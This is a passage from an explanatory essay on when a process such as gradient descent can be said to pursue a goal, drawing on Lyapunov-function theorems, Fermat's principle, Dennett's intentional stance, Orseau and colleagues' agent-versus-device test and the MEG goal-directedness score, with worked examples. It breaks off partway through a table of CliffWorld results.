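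Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proved that it is, given a suitable way of measuring distance. Their theorem covers any system whose state determines its direction and speed, as long as it has a strict Lyapunov function. The steepest direction is the one with the biggest fall per unit of distance, so it depends on how one measures distance. For a small step that takes the leaf *a* units inwards and *b* units sideways, define the length as

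√(a² + (a − b)²)

A step of one unit straight inwards then has length √2, or about 1.41, while a step of one unit inwards and one sideways has length 1. Both steps bring the leaf one unit closer to the drain, so the diagonal step is steeper than the straight one, and it is also the steepest of all possible steps.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, apply the same idea to the rules by which brains and neural networks learn. For small steps, any rule that lowers a loss is steepest descent under some measure of distance. This holds even if the loss sometimes rises, provided it is lower at the end of every stretch of a given length than at the start, because its average over such a stretch then falls steadily.

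They also calculate how much one has to distort distance to get this result. If the system moves at an angle ψ to ordinary steepest descent, the smallest possible distortion is

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

This is 1 when the system moves straight downhill, 5.8 for the leaf, which moves at 45°, and about 13,000 at 89°. We can describe all these systems as descending, but the description is much more contrived for some than for others.

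The theorem excludes some systems, such as a planet that repeats the same orbit forever. The planet has no strict Lyapunov function, because no quantity can keep falling throughout an orbit and return to its starting value. But Shoji and colleagues treat time as an extra variable to handle losses that change over time, and with that addition even the planet has such a function, because the negative of time always falls. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* also puts systems that conserve a quantity and systems that lose one into a single mathematical form.

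A further limit applies where a system comes to rest. Bárta shows in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that for spirals like the leaf's, no measure of distance works both at the resting point and around it, whichever smooth function the system is supposed to descend.

Bárta also shows that the function needn't be unique. Suppose someone keeps the ends of the hot metal bar at zero degrees. As the bar cools, the total of the squared temperatures along it and the total of the squared temperature slopes both fall. The bar descends each function as steeply as possible, under a different measure of distance. Nothing in the way it cools favours one over the other as its goal.

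Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, warn neuroscientists about the freedom to choose a metric. They imagine a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by crossing a map's contour lines at right angles. If the map is stretched diagonally, the same method gives a different route. Changing variables has a similar effect on gradient descent. Suppose x starts at 2 and descends the function (x − 1)². By the time x reaches 1.61, a version that applies the textbook rule to √x has already brought x to 1.07.

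A function alone doesn't predict a system's path, even if the system descends it as steeply as possible. Predicting the path also requires a measure of distance, which for n variables means choosing n(n + 1)/2 functions. A model of 1,000 connections between brain cells would need 500,500 of them.

### The quickest route for light

Physics has its own way of describing ordinary processes as if they were aiming at something. According to Fermat's principle, light travels between two points by the route that takes the least time. Suppose a lamp hangs 3 metres above a pool and a fish is 4 metres below the surface, 7 metres away horizontally. Light travels about 4/3 times as fast in air as in water. If it enters the water x metres along from the point below the lamp, the journey takes

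T(x) = [√(3² + x²) + (4/3) √(4² + (7 − x)²)] / c

where c is the speed of light in air, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second).

| Where the light enters | Distance in air | Distance in water | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m along (a straight line) | 4.24 m | 5.66 m | 39.31 ns |
| 4 m along | 5 m | 5 m | 38.92 ns |
| 5 m along | 5.83 m | 4.47 m | 39.34 ns |

The time is shortest where the slope of T is zero, which gives

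x / √(3² + x²) = (4/3) (7 − x) / √(4² + (7 − x)²)

At x = 4, both sides equal 0.8. The fractions are the sines of the angles between the light and the vertical, so this equation is Snell's law, the ordinary rule for how light bends when it enters water. The two principles predict the same route.

Snell's law requires only the angle at which the light meets the surface, not the position of the fish. Fermat's principle does require the fish's position, but the physicist chooses the fish as the endpoint. Any other point along the ray would do equally well, so it would be odd to call the fish the light's goal.

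"Least time" isn't quite right either, because the principle requires only that the slope of the travel time be zero, as Harris observed of gradient descent. If a lamp and an eye are at equal distances on either side of the centre of a round room with mirrored walls, light reaches the eye from the point on the wall halfway between them, although going by way of a neighbouring point would be quicker. The same qualification applies to the principle of least action in mechanics, which restates Newton's laws for things like thrown balls.

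### Asking more of the function

A natural response to all this is to allow only simple functions as goals. The simplest function of all gives every outcome the same value, and everything maximises it, so one would have to exclude ties as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper problem when they asked whether simplicity could reveal what people want from what they do. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a planner, the more or less rational procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. Three such pairs fit any behaviour:

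- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces this behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does

They measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Every pair of planner and reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and these three are hardly more complex. A sensible account of someone's wants and mistakes contains more information, so its program will usually be longer. Simplicity also can't distinguish a chess player who wants to win and plays badly from one who wants to lose and plays well, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length.

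Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language and present some of these results as only semi-formal. The problem is also less severe for gradient descent, because we know its "planner" and are unsure only about the function.

Another response is to require the description in terms of a goal to be shorter than a record of the behaviour. This excludes Shah's function, which contains a complete copy of what the system does, and the robot that moves at random, whose movements have no shorter description. But a ball and a clock still pass. For example, "it rolls to the lowest point" is much shorter than a list of the ball's positions. The description in terms of a goal must also do better than a short description of the mechanism, which one can test by comparing the two with Bayes' rule. For gradient descent this comparison is close, because the update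 rule already contains the slope of the loss.

One could also require the same function to fit when conditions change. If glass replaces the water in the pool, travel time still predicts the light's route once someone has measured how fast light travels in glass. Shah's function fails this test only if it must be written down before the change. If it covers what the system would do in every possible situation, it fits all of them, just as the invented environment for the box covers every sequence of lights. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that watching a person in many environments reveals their reward function if the person acts optimally, but may not if nobody knows how irrational they are.

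Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks that whether behaviour looks coherent depends mostly on human judgement about what is relevant. He imagines someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted $150 if only places matter, but if whole journeys can matter, perhaps they like going round in circles. Even treating the traveller as back in the same state takes some judgement, because they are now older and have new memories. People ignore such differences because they consider them unimportant, but no theorem requires an agent to ignore them. Ngo would rather talk about goal-directedness and admit that it is partly subjective.

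One could try to make this less subjective by treating two histories as the same unless some optimisation process in the world is likely to distinguish between them. No utility function could then single out one random sequence of twitches, because nothing would have selected for that exact sequence. This may help predict what training or natural selection will produce, but it is less useful for deciding whether training or natural selection itself has a goal, because it assumes we already know which processes optimise and what they respond to.

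### Looking for a hidden slope

So far the observer has known which space the system moves through, but this isn't always the case. A person might improve an idea in small steps through a hidden space of ideas, while an observer sees only speech or electrical activity in the brain, where the steps may look large and irregular. One proposal for finding such a space is to train a neural network to translate the visible states into hidden ones and back, while keeping successive hidden states close together. If no translation works, perhaps the system isn't searching in small steps.

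A single path can't settle the matter. As long as no state occurs twice, one can label each state with the number of steps that remain. The labels then fall by exactly one at each step until they reach zero. This works for any list of numbers without repeats, even a random one.

Several paths provide more evidence than one, because the same translation has to work for all of them, and one that fits the first ten may fail on the eleventh. But the result still depends on which translations and measures of distance the observer allows. Surace and colleagues point out that if the measure of distance is already known, one can systematically check whether a system follows steepest descent. With ordinary distance in two dimensions, the horizontal speed must change with vertical position at the same rate as the vertical speed changes with horizontal position.

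Suppose a leaf is drifting towards a drain at the origin, and at position (x, y) its horizontal speed is −x − y and its vertical speed is x − y. Under the ordinary definition of distance, the leaf can be following steepest descent on some function only if its horizontal speed changes with y at the same rate as its vertical speed changes with x. These rates are −1 and 1, so the leaf isn't following steepest descent on any function. Under a different definition of distance, the same path can count as steepest descent.

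### Naming the function first

Surace and colleagues recommend choosing the measure of distance, preferably for biological reasons, before checking whether the system fits it. For instance, the measure might reflect the energy a brain cell uses to change each of its properties. A theory that fixes both the function and the distance in advance predicts a particular path, and an experiment can show that the prediction is wrong.

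According to Fermat's principle, light takes the path that minimises its travel time, and this claim could be tested. Given the way light bends, the principle requires light to travel more slowly in water than in air, whereas Newton's particle theory required it to travel faster. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. Had he found the opposite, saying that light minimises something else would have meant giving up the claim that it minimises time.

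The loss in neural network training is also fixed before the run begins, because an engineer has to write it down. The prediction that a run will lower this loss could turn out to be false, as a similar prediction would for Flint's program with a starting guess of 25, but the prediction that it will lower some function can't be false if any function counts.

A failed prediction doesn't always show that the system lacks the goal, since a chess player who loses may still have wanted to win. The failure is evidence against the goal only when combined with an assumption about how well the system pursues it. A successful prediction isn't conclusive either, because Foucault's test confirmed the prediction about light, and it still seems wrong to say that light has the goal of arriving early.

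## When does ascribing a goal predict better than the mechanism?

Fermat's principle and Snell's law give the same route for a ray of light, so someone who knows Snell's law can't predict anything more by supposing that the light aims to arrive early. But a chess computer's opponent can predict many of its moves by supposing that it aims to win, and usually has no other practical way to predict them. Dennett built his account of beliefs and desires on this kind of predictive advantage.

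### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies for predicting the computer's next move, which he called stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a computer will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle they could trace the energy from a key press through every component until the computer printed its reply, but nobody could keep track of so many variables. People mostly take this stance towards a computer when something has gone wrong, for instance to predict that it won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

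Someone using the design stance assumes that each part of the machine does its job, whatever the machine is made of. If they know the program, they can predict its move by following the instructions by hand. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the more familiar example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken, and predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires physics.

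The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. For the chess computer, the observer assumes that it knows the current position and wants checkmate, then looks for the best move. According to Dennett, perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, so the method greatly narrows the options even when it can't single out one move.

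Each stance gives quicker predictions than the one before, but its predictions can fail in more ways. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine breaks, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the machine works perfectly but plays badly. The same person can use all three on the same computer without contradiction, as its repairman, its programmer and its opponent. When the Go champion Lee Se-dol played the program AlphaGo, he couldn't predict its moves from its code. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously* (Bridewell, 2022) points out that he could only ask what a rational opponent would do to win.

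### Why the lectern doesn't count

The intentional stance works, at least a little, on a surprising range of things. Dennett mentions clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that danger has passed, and apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that it is spring. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one, so the way to protect a water pump is to make a better path more obvious.

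Ascribing beliefs and desires also seems to work on the lectern from which Dennett was speaking. A rational lectern that believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there would keep still, as this one does. If predicting a thing's behaviour in this way is enough to show that it has beliefs and desires, then everything has them.

Dennett answers that ascribing attitudes to the lectern gives nobody any new predictive power, because we already knew that it would stay put and chose the attitudes to fit. His criterion is that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) explains that volume matters because one successful prediction counts for little. With people, we can produce as many predictions as we like about situations we have never considered before, and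 most come true. We derive them all from the assumption that people are rational, so nobody has to learn thousands of separate psychological laws.

Requiring a goal to help predict behaviour also rules out Shah's function, which awards a point for whatever a creature does. Nobody can use this function to predict the behaviour, because they would have to know the behaviour before they could write the function down.

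Ascribing a goal to a falling stone fails for a slightly different reason. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of the stone's path, whereas Newton's laws give both the shape and the landing place. Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, treats the thermostat as the simplest artefact to which one can apply the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

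Any beliefs we grant the thermostat are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism, with a different sensor and switch, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and makes its beliefs more definite. He sees no point at which a mere mechanism becomes a believer.

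Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a test that gives a clearer result for simple cases, which is whether ascribing a goal unites behaviours that the mechanism does not. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells, and a physiologist is unlikely to find anything these behaviours share that the animal's other behaviours lack. Saying that the animal wants food unites them. A thermostat has only one mechanism for keeping the room warm, so the mechanism already unites its behaviour. The same is true of a ball in a valley and of a program that applies one update rule at every step, which counts against the view that gradient descent has a goal.

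### How much a pattern saves

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to make the idea of a saving more exact. He drew a frame of 900 black or white dots, printed in alternating bars with some dots wrong. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Ten bits are enough to number 900 positions, so the list adds about 90 bits to the short description of the bars. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if any description is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has found it.

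If half the dots were wrong, the description plus its list of exceptions would be no shorter than the original. There would be no pattern left to describe, even though the printing program had started with bars.

His main example is the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, and every other cell is off. Applying this rule is enough to predict everything that will happen on the grid. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, changing shape on the way but regularly returning to their original shape. One of these, the glider, has five cells and moves one square diagonally every four ticks. Someone who knows this can predict where a glider will be without applying the rule to each cell, provided that nothing gets in its way.

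In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer from gliders and other patterns in Conway's Game of Life, using about ten trillion cells, and program it to play chess. An observer who knew how to read the cells could take the intentional stance, treating the computer as trying to win, and predict its next move by looking for a good one. Otherwise, they would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

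We know gradient descent's rule completely, but that isn't enough to rule out its having a goal. The rule of the Game of Life is even simpler, and an observer who knows it perfectly can still save an enormous amount of work by treating part of the grid as a chess player. On Dennett's view, whether a system has a goal depends on how much work describing it that way saves.

### A visitor who can calculate everything

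The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to accounts on which having beliefs means being predictable by the intentional stance. If Martians were so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the positions of particles, they would need the stance for us no more than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. On such accounts, it seems that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers less clever than the Martians.

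Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. He could have ordered the shares with countless other movements, or a different broker could have ordered them, and the effect on the market would have been practically the same. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a pattern in the world they are predicting.

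He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They overhear a Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating details such as how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision, so the Earthling's success without those calculations would seem like magic to the Martian.

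Dennett accepts in *Get Real* that the Martians could capture the broker's pattern in physical terms, using some unimaginably long list of all the arrangements of particles that amount to ordering 500 shares. He points out that one could make a similar list for "is a herbivore", and nobody concludes that herbivores aren't real. The Martians would also see a simple regularity running through all the cases on their list and have no explanation for it.

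This seems to me a good defence of the claim that the pattern is objective, but it is less clear that the pattern should be called a goal in every case. Marbles released from different points on the rim of a bowl all end up at the bottom, and a Martian who calculated each path separately could miss that regularity too. But to describe it, we would only need to say that the bottom is an attractor.

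### Answers from a table

A second objection is that behaviour can't be enough, because a system could behave intelligently without any intelligence inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table. If its replies are good enough, we can predict them from the intentional stance as well as we can predict a person's. The machine therefore meets Dennett's criterion, even though it only looks up replies.

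Dennett thinks that looking things up is often a sign of intelligence. Navigators go to sea with tables of answers to hard problems in spherical trigonometry, and it would be silly to call them mindless for using them. He imagines discovering that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night preparing and memorising witty replies. We might be disappointed, but the jokes would still be his. Somebody has to do the thinking, and it doesn't much matter whether they do it at the time or in advance.

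The table would also be impossibly big. If the opponent has 30 legal moves each turn, a chess table with a reply to every sequence of ten opposing moves would need 30¹⁰ entries, or about 590 trillion, and ten moves often cover only the opening. Dennett accepts that such a table could in principle arise by accident, but he gives that possibility no more weight than a biologist would give to a cow giving birth to a shark.

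But Wilde's case is easier than Block's, because Wilde both prepared the replies and delivered them. If a person compiles the table and a machine delivers the replies, the goal may belong to the person, just as a bottle cap's purpose comes from its designer. Dennett admits that inspecting the machine might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was. So the stance's success is evidence that intelligence went into the behaviour somewhere, but it doesn't always show whose goal the behaviour serves.

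### When two observers disagree

A third objection is that Dennett's theory seems to make goals a matter of opinion, because he wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. He set out to discourage this reading in *True Believers*. Each of us is free to take the stance or not, he says, but how well it works is a matter of fact, so someone who refuses to treat the chess computer as a player will lose to it.

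Dennett does allow for some disagreements that no fact could settle. Brown and Jones might predict what Ella will do using different ideas of what she believes and wants. Their predictions usually agree. When they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find anything in the failures that would improve their account. Dennett says that they have found two different patterns, both real, and that there is no further fact about which one describes her actual beliefs.

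Jones and Brown may also want different things from a prediction. Jones might use a crude pattern that is often wrong but quick to apply, while Brown spends hours on a subtle one that is wrong only 5% of the time. If they bet on their predictions, Jones might make more money because he can place more bets. Dennett compares this to engineers who use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's because it is easier and accurate enough.

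The objection is therefore partly right. It is an objective fact whether a description saves a given observer work, but the same description may save nothing for an observer with other knowledge and more time. If two descriptions do equally well, it may be a mistake to look for the system's one true goal. Dennett expects that two very different interpretations would hardly ever fit a person's behaviour equally well, because that behaviour is so rich. This is more likely to happen with simple systems, whose behaviour is less rich.

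### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues provide a way to calculate which stance predicts better in a given case, which Dennett doesn't. They compare two ways of describing the same behaviour, leaving the design stance aside.

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" gives two ways to describe the same system. A "device" description is a rule that gives the probabilities of the system's next action, based on what it has observed and done so far. An "agent" description uses a goal. The observer supplies a model of the environment, calculates which actions would best achieve the goal there, and expects the system to choose those actions most of the time.

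Nobody knows in advance which device or which agent the system might be, so the observer considers many. For each candidate, they calculate the probability that it would have produced the observed actions, then take a weighted average over all the candidate devices. This average is called a mixture. A second mixture covers the agents. If the observer starts with even odds between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

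P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability that the mixture gives to the actions.

These probabilities are tiny for a long series of actions, so Orseau and colleagues report their negative logarithms. A lower number means a better prediction. If the two numbers differ by d, the odds in favour of the better description are e^d to 1, so a difference of only 7 gives odds of about 1,100 to 1.

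They tested the method in a gridworld, a simple maze on a grid, where a yellow triangle moved up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters could choose its moves.

A device in this world reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible moves, there are 24 situations, and a device has a rule for each. The mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 when a situation first comes up. If the triangle has made the same move in all n earlier visits to that situation, the probability that it does so again is

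(n + 1) / (n + 4)

which is 2/5 on the second visit, 1/2 on the third, and close to 1 after many. Habits therefore soon become cheap to describe. For example, circling a two-by-two block of empty cells for 25 steps takes four rules, each used six or seven times, and comes to about 18.1. Picking moves at random with equal probability would come to 34.7.

An agent in this world is trying to reach one of the four balloons. At each step, it makes one of the best moves towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε, and some other move with probability ε. The mixture gives the four balloons equal weight and averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1, so it includes careless agents as well as perfect ones.

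Here are the results for five series of moves, with the odds worked out from the reported figures:

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
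| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

Most of these agree with what a person watching the triangle would probably say. For the circles, the goal description does worse than random guessing (37.48 against 34.7, where higher is worse).

The inefficient route to the blue balloon is a less surprising success for the agents than it may look. A move in the wrong direction wastes two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so 30 wasted steps can come from as few as 15 mistakes. Orseau and colleagues add that the balloon was hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. A device that sees only one cell ahead would be unlikely to get there by habit.

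The odds for this clumsy route are about a hundred times higher than for the perfect walk to the magenta balloon because the clumsy route is harder to explain by simple reactions, even though it doesn't show a stronger pursuit of a goal. The odds measure how strongly the evidence favours one kind of description, not how goal-directed the system is, which requires graded measures.

The result for the random moves means even less. Assigning equal probabilities to all four moves would score 138.6, better than both mixtures. The observer considers only two kinds of explanation, so one of them has to win even when both are poor.

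### Changing goals on the way

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. Describing the triangle as a device scored 64.49, where lower is better, while describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, because the whole route was a very poor way to reach either balloon. The odds favoured the device description by about a trillion to 1.

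Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, so that switches become rarer over time. For exactly the same moves by the triangle, the agents' score fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in their favour.

Letting the goal change adds a penalty of at most ln(t + 1) to the score of an agent that never switches, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. The penalty is small here, but without it an observer could assign a new goal at every step and explain any series of moves, as with Shah's function.

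### What the odds depend on

The observer also has to choose which goals to consider. Following the walls counted heavily towards classing the triangle as a device, but "stay close to the wall" wasn't one of the four goals, which were all about balloons. Orseau and colleagues say that one might be tempted to describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls, until one notices the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That seems right, but their calculation didn't compare this rule with any goal about walls.

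A longer list of goals can also weaken the case for an agent. With equal weights, each of four goals starts with a probability of 1/4, but each of 4,000 starts with 1/4,000. If none of the extra goals explained the straight walk to the magenta balloon, its score as an agent would rise by 6.9 to about 18.2, slightly worse than its score as a device. Keeping the four goals but starting with odds of 1,000 to 1 against agents would also reverse the verdict on that walk, but not on any of the others that favoured an agent.

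The test also assumes that the agent knows the maze. The calculation uses a complete map to find the best moves, but the device has no map and no memory beyond its last move. A device that could detect its position could reach the balloon by following a stored direction for each cell. In principle, the method can handle agents that are wrong or uncertain about their environment, but the observer then has to consider the agent's possible beliefs as well as its possible goals.

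For a more general version, Orseau and colleagues suggest treating every possible computer program as a device and giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that shorter programs count for more. However, a program can contain a planner and a goal, so an agent can also be described as a device. Adding the planner takes a fixed number of bits, so the agents' advantage can never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observer watches.

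One can instead penalise programs for their running time, which counts against a device that plans. But an agent's planning is part of the method and incurs no penalty, so almost everything may now look like an agent. As one possible correction, Orseau and colleagues propose making complicated goals less probable, for example by doubling the penalty for each bit. The method does not determine how large the correction should be.

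The same question of who has to do the planning comes up with AlphaGo. One of its neural networks can play well by reacting to the board, without searching through future moves. Orseau and colleagues say that the network's huge list of weights makes a mechanical description complicated, whereas "it wants to win at the game of Go" is very simple. That description is short, but an observer has to know how to play Go well to predict moves from it.

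### Gradient descent in one valley

Orseau and colleagues don't apply their method to gradient descent, but an invented example shows how the comparison would go. Take the function (x − 3)², which has a single valley with its bottom at 3, and start from x = 8. The slope is 2(x − 3). These are the first four steps for two step sizes:

| Step size | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
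| 0.1 | 8 | 7 | 6.2 | 5.56 | 5.048 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.96 | 3.008 |

The update rule predicts every number in the table. "It seeks the bottom" predicts that x will end up at 3 in both runs. As with the falling stone, it doesn't predict the path, which approaches 3 from one side in one run and jumps back and forth across it in the other. With a step size of 1.1, it also gets the endpoint wrong, because x overshoots 3 by more each time.

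Suppose an observer records x to one decimal place for the first three steps of the slower run. If "it seeks the bottom" means that each step brings x closer to 3, with every closer position equally likely, then there are 99 possible positions for the first step, 79 for the second and 63 for the third. This description gives the actual path a probability of about 1 in 490,000, while the update rule gives it a probability of 1. Even if the observer doesn't know the step size and has to consider 1,000 equally likely values, the rule gives the path a probability at least 490 times as high as the goal description does.

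A less crude version of the goal would predict more, such as the size of each step. But as it became more accurate, it would turn into the update rule.

If the observer records only where x ends up, the goal does much better, because it predicts 3 without a starting point or a step size. But someone who has the rule can also predict this with a little algebra. At a step size of 0.1, each step leaves 80% of the remaining distance to 3, so the position after a thousand steps is as easy to calculate as the position after one. The engineer who wrote this program therefore gains almost nothing by ascribing a goal to it.

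Ascribing a goal helps an observer who knows the function but not the procedure. The program might be using gradient descent, or Newton's method, which also uses the curvature and would jump from 8 to 3 in a single step, or it might be trying points at random and keeping the best. These procedures use different update rules, but an observer who knows the program is meant to find the lowest point can predict roughly where each will finish. The Martians lacked this kind of knowledge about the stockbroker, who could have ordered his shares in many ways.

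Even so, this observer is using only a small part of the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can change their prediction of its next move by supposing that it has overlooked a threat, or that it values a bishop more than a knight. The observer of a program in a single valley has no beliefs to vary or competing desires to weigh. They have only an end point to predict, and "x will settle at 3" predicts it just as well as "the program wants x to be 3".

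Engineers who train large neural networks have a harder problem than the engineer who wrote this program. They know the update rule, but they have to run the training to find out exactly which weights it will produce. Before they start, they can still predict that the loss will probably fall, which helps them decide whether to pay for the run.

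## Can behaviour show how far a process pursues a goal?

An engineer can predict that a training run will lower the loss without knowing how strongly the run pursues a low loss, or whether "pursues" is the right word. Orseau and colleagues calculate odds that measure only the evidence for a goal. Other AI researchers have proposed graded scores, and experiments to test whether a system adapts its behaviour when someone changes its surroundings.

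### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's criterion into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system scores highly for a goal if the assumption that it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour much better than chance.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each with probability one half. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves left or right. Calculating its score takes four steps:

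1. Draw a causal model. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose a decision variable and a target variable. Here the decision is the mouse's move and the target is whether it gets the cheese. A utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy assumes something about how well the mouse does, and as little as possible about anything else.
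4. Find which of these policies best predicts the actual mouse, and subtract the score that a coin toss would get.

The most random policies all have the same form. They move towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β measures how rational the mouse is. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it goes to the cheese more and more reliably.

Suppose that the actual mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the policy that fits it has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8. The quality of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

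0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A coin toss gets ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (a nat is like a bit, but based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always succeeds can be predicted with certainty, so it gets the highest possible score, 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time therefore gets 28% of that.

A predictable process can still score low. A mouse that always runs right, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. No assumption about how much it wants cheese predicts its moves better than a coin toss, so it scores 0. If the target were the mouse's final position instead, the same mouse would score 0.69.

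### What follows from the definition

MacDermott and colleagues proved several properties of the score:

- Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, makes no difference. An older method that keeps β at 1 doesn't have this property. It predicts the perfect mouse with an average logarithm of −0.13 if the utilities are 1 and −1, and −0.018 if they are 2 and −2, so the mouse would seem keener on cheese because somebody had doubled the numbers.
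- The score is never below zero, and a system that acts completely at random gets zero. The maximum is the sum, over all the decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A system reaches it if it follows the only optimal policy.
- A system scores zero for anything it can't affect.
- If a decision affects a distant target only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as highly for the intermediate state as for the target, when each score uses the best-fitting utility function. Anyone looking for signs that a system is pursuing an outcome next week can therefore look at what it brings about tomorrow.

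Because the multiplier can be negative, the first property has the odd consequence that reliably bringing about the worst outcome scores as highly as reliably bringing about the best. For example, a mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, with β equal to −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, and a mouse that always misses the cheese isn't missing it by accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can give negative scores to policies that do worse than chance.

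A rolling ball also scores as highly as a mouse. Suppose x starts at 8 in a valley whose lowest point is at 3, and a simplified version of gradient descent moves it one unit downhill at each of five steps. If the target is the final position, and positions nearer to 3 have higher utility, only five moves to the left maximise utility. The program gets the maximum score of five times ln 2, or about 3.5 nats. A ball that rolls from 8 to 3 gets the same score if an observer notes its direction after every unit. Both score highly because MEG compares predictions based on the goal with chance, whereas Dennett's criterion compares them with what the observer could predict from the mechanism.

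### The cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A simulated agent has to get from one corner to another without falling off the cliff between them, and 30% of the time the wind pushes it a square towards the cliff. The agent gains 10 points in the goal area, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. They calculated the best policy for goal areas of different sizes and scored each policy for the actual reward. They also trained a small neural network to find the utility function that gave the policy the highest score.

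| Squares in the goal area | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

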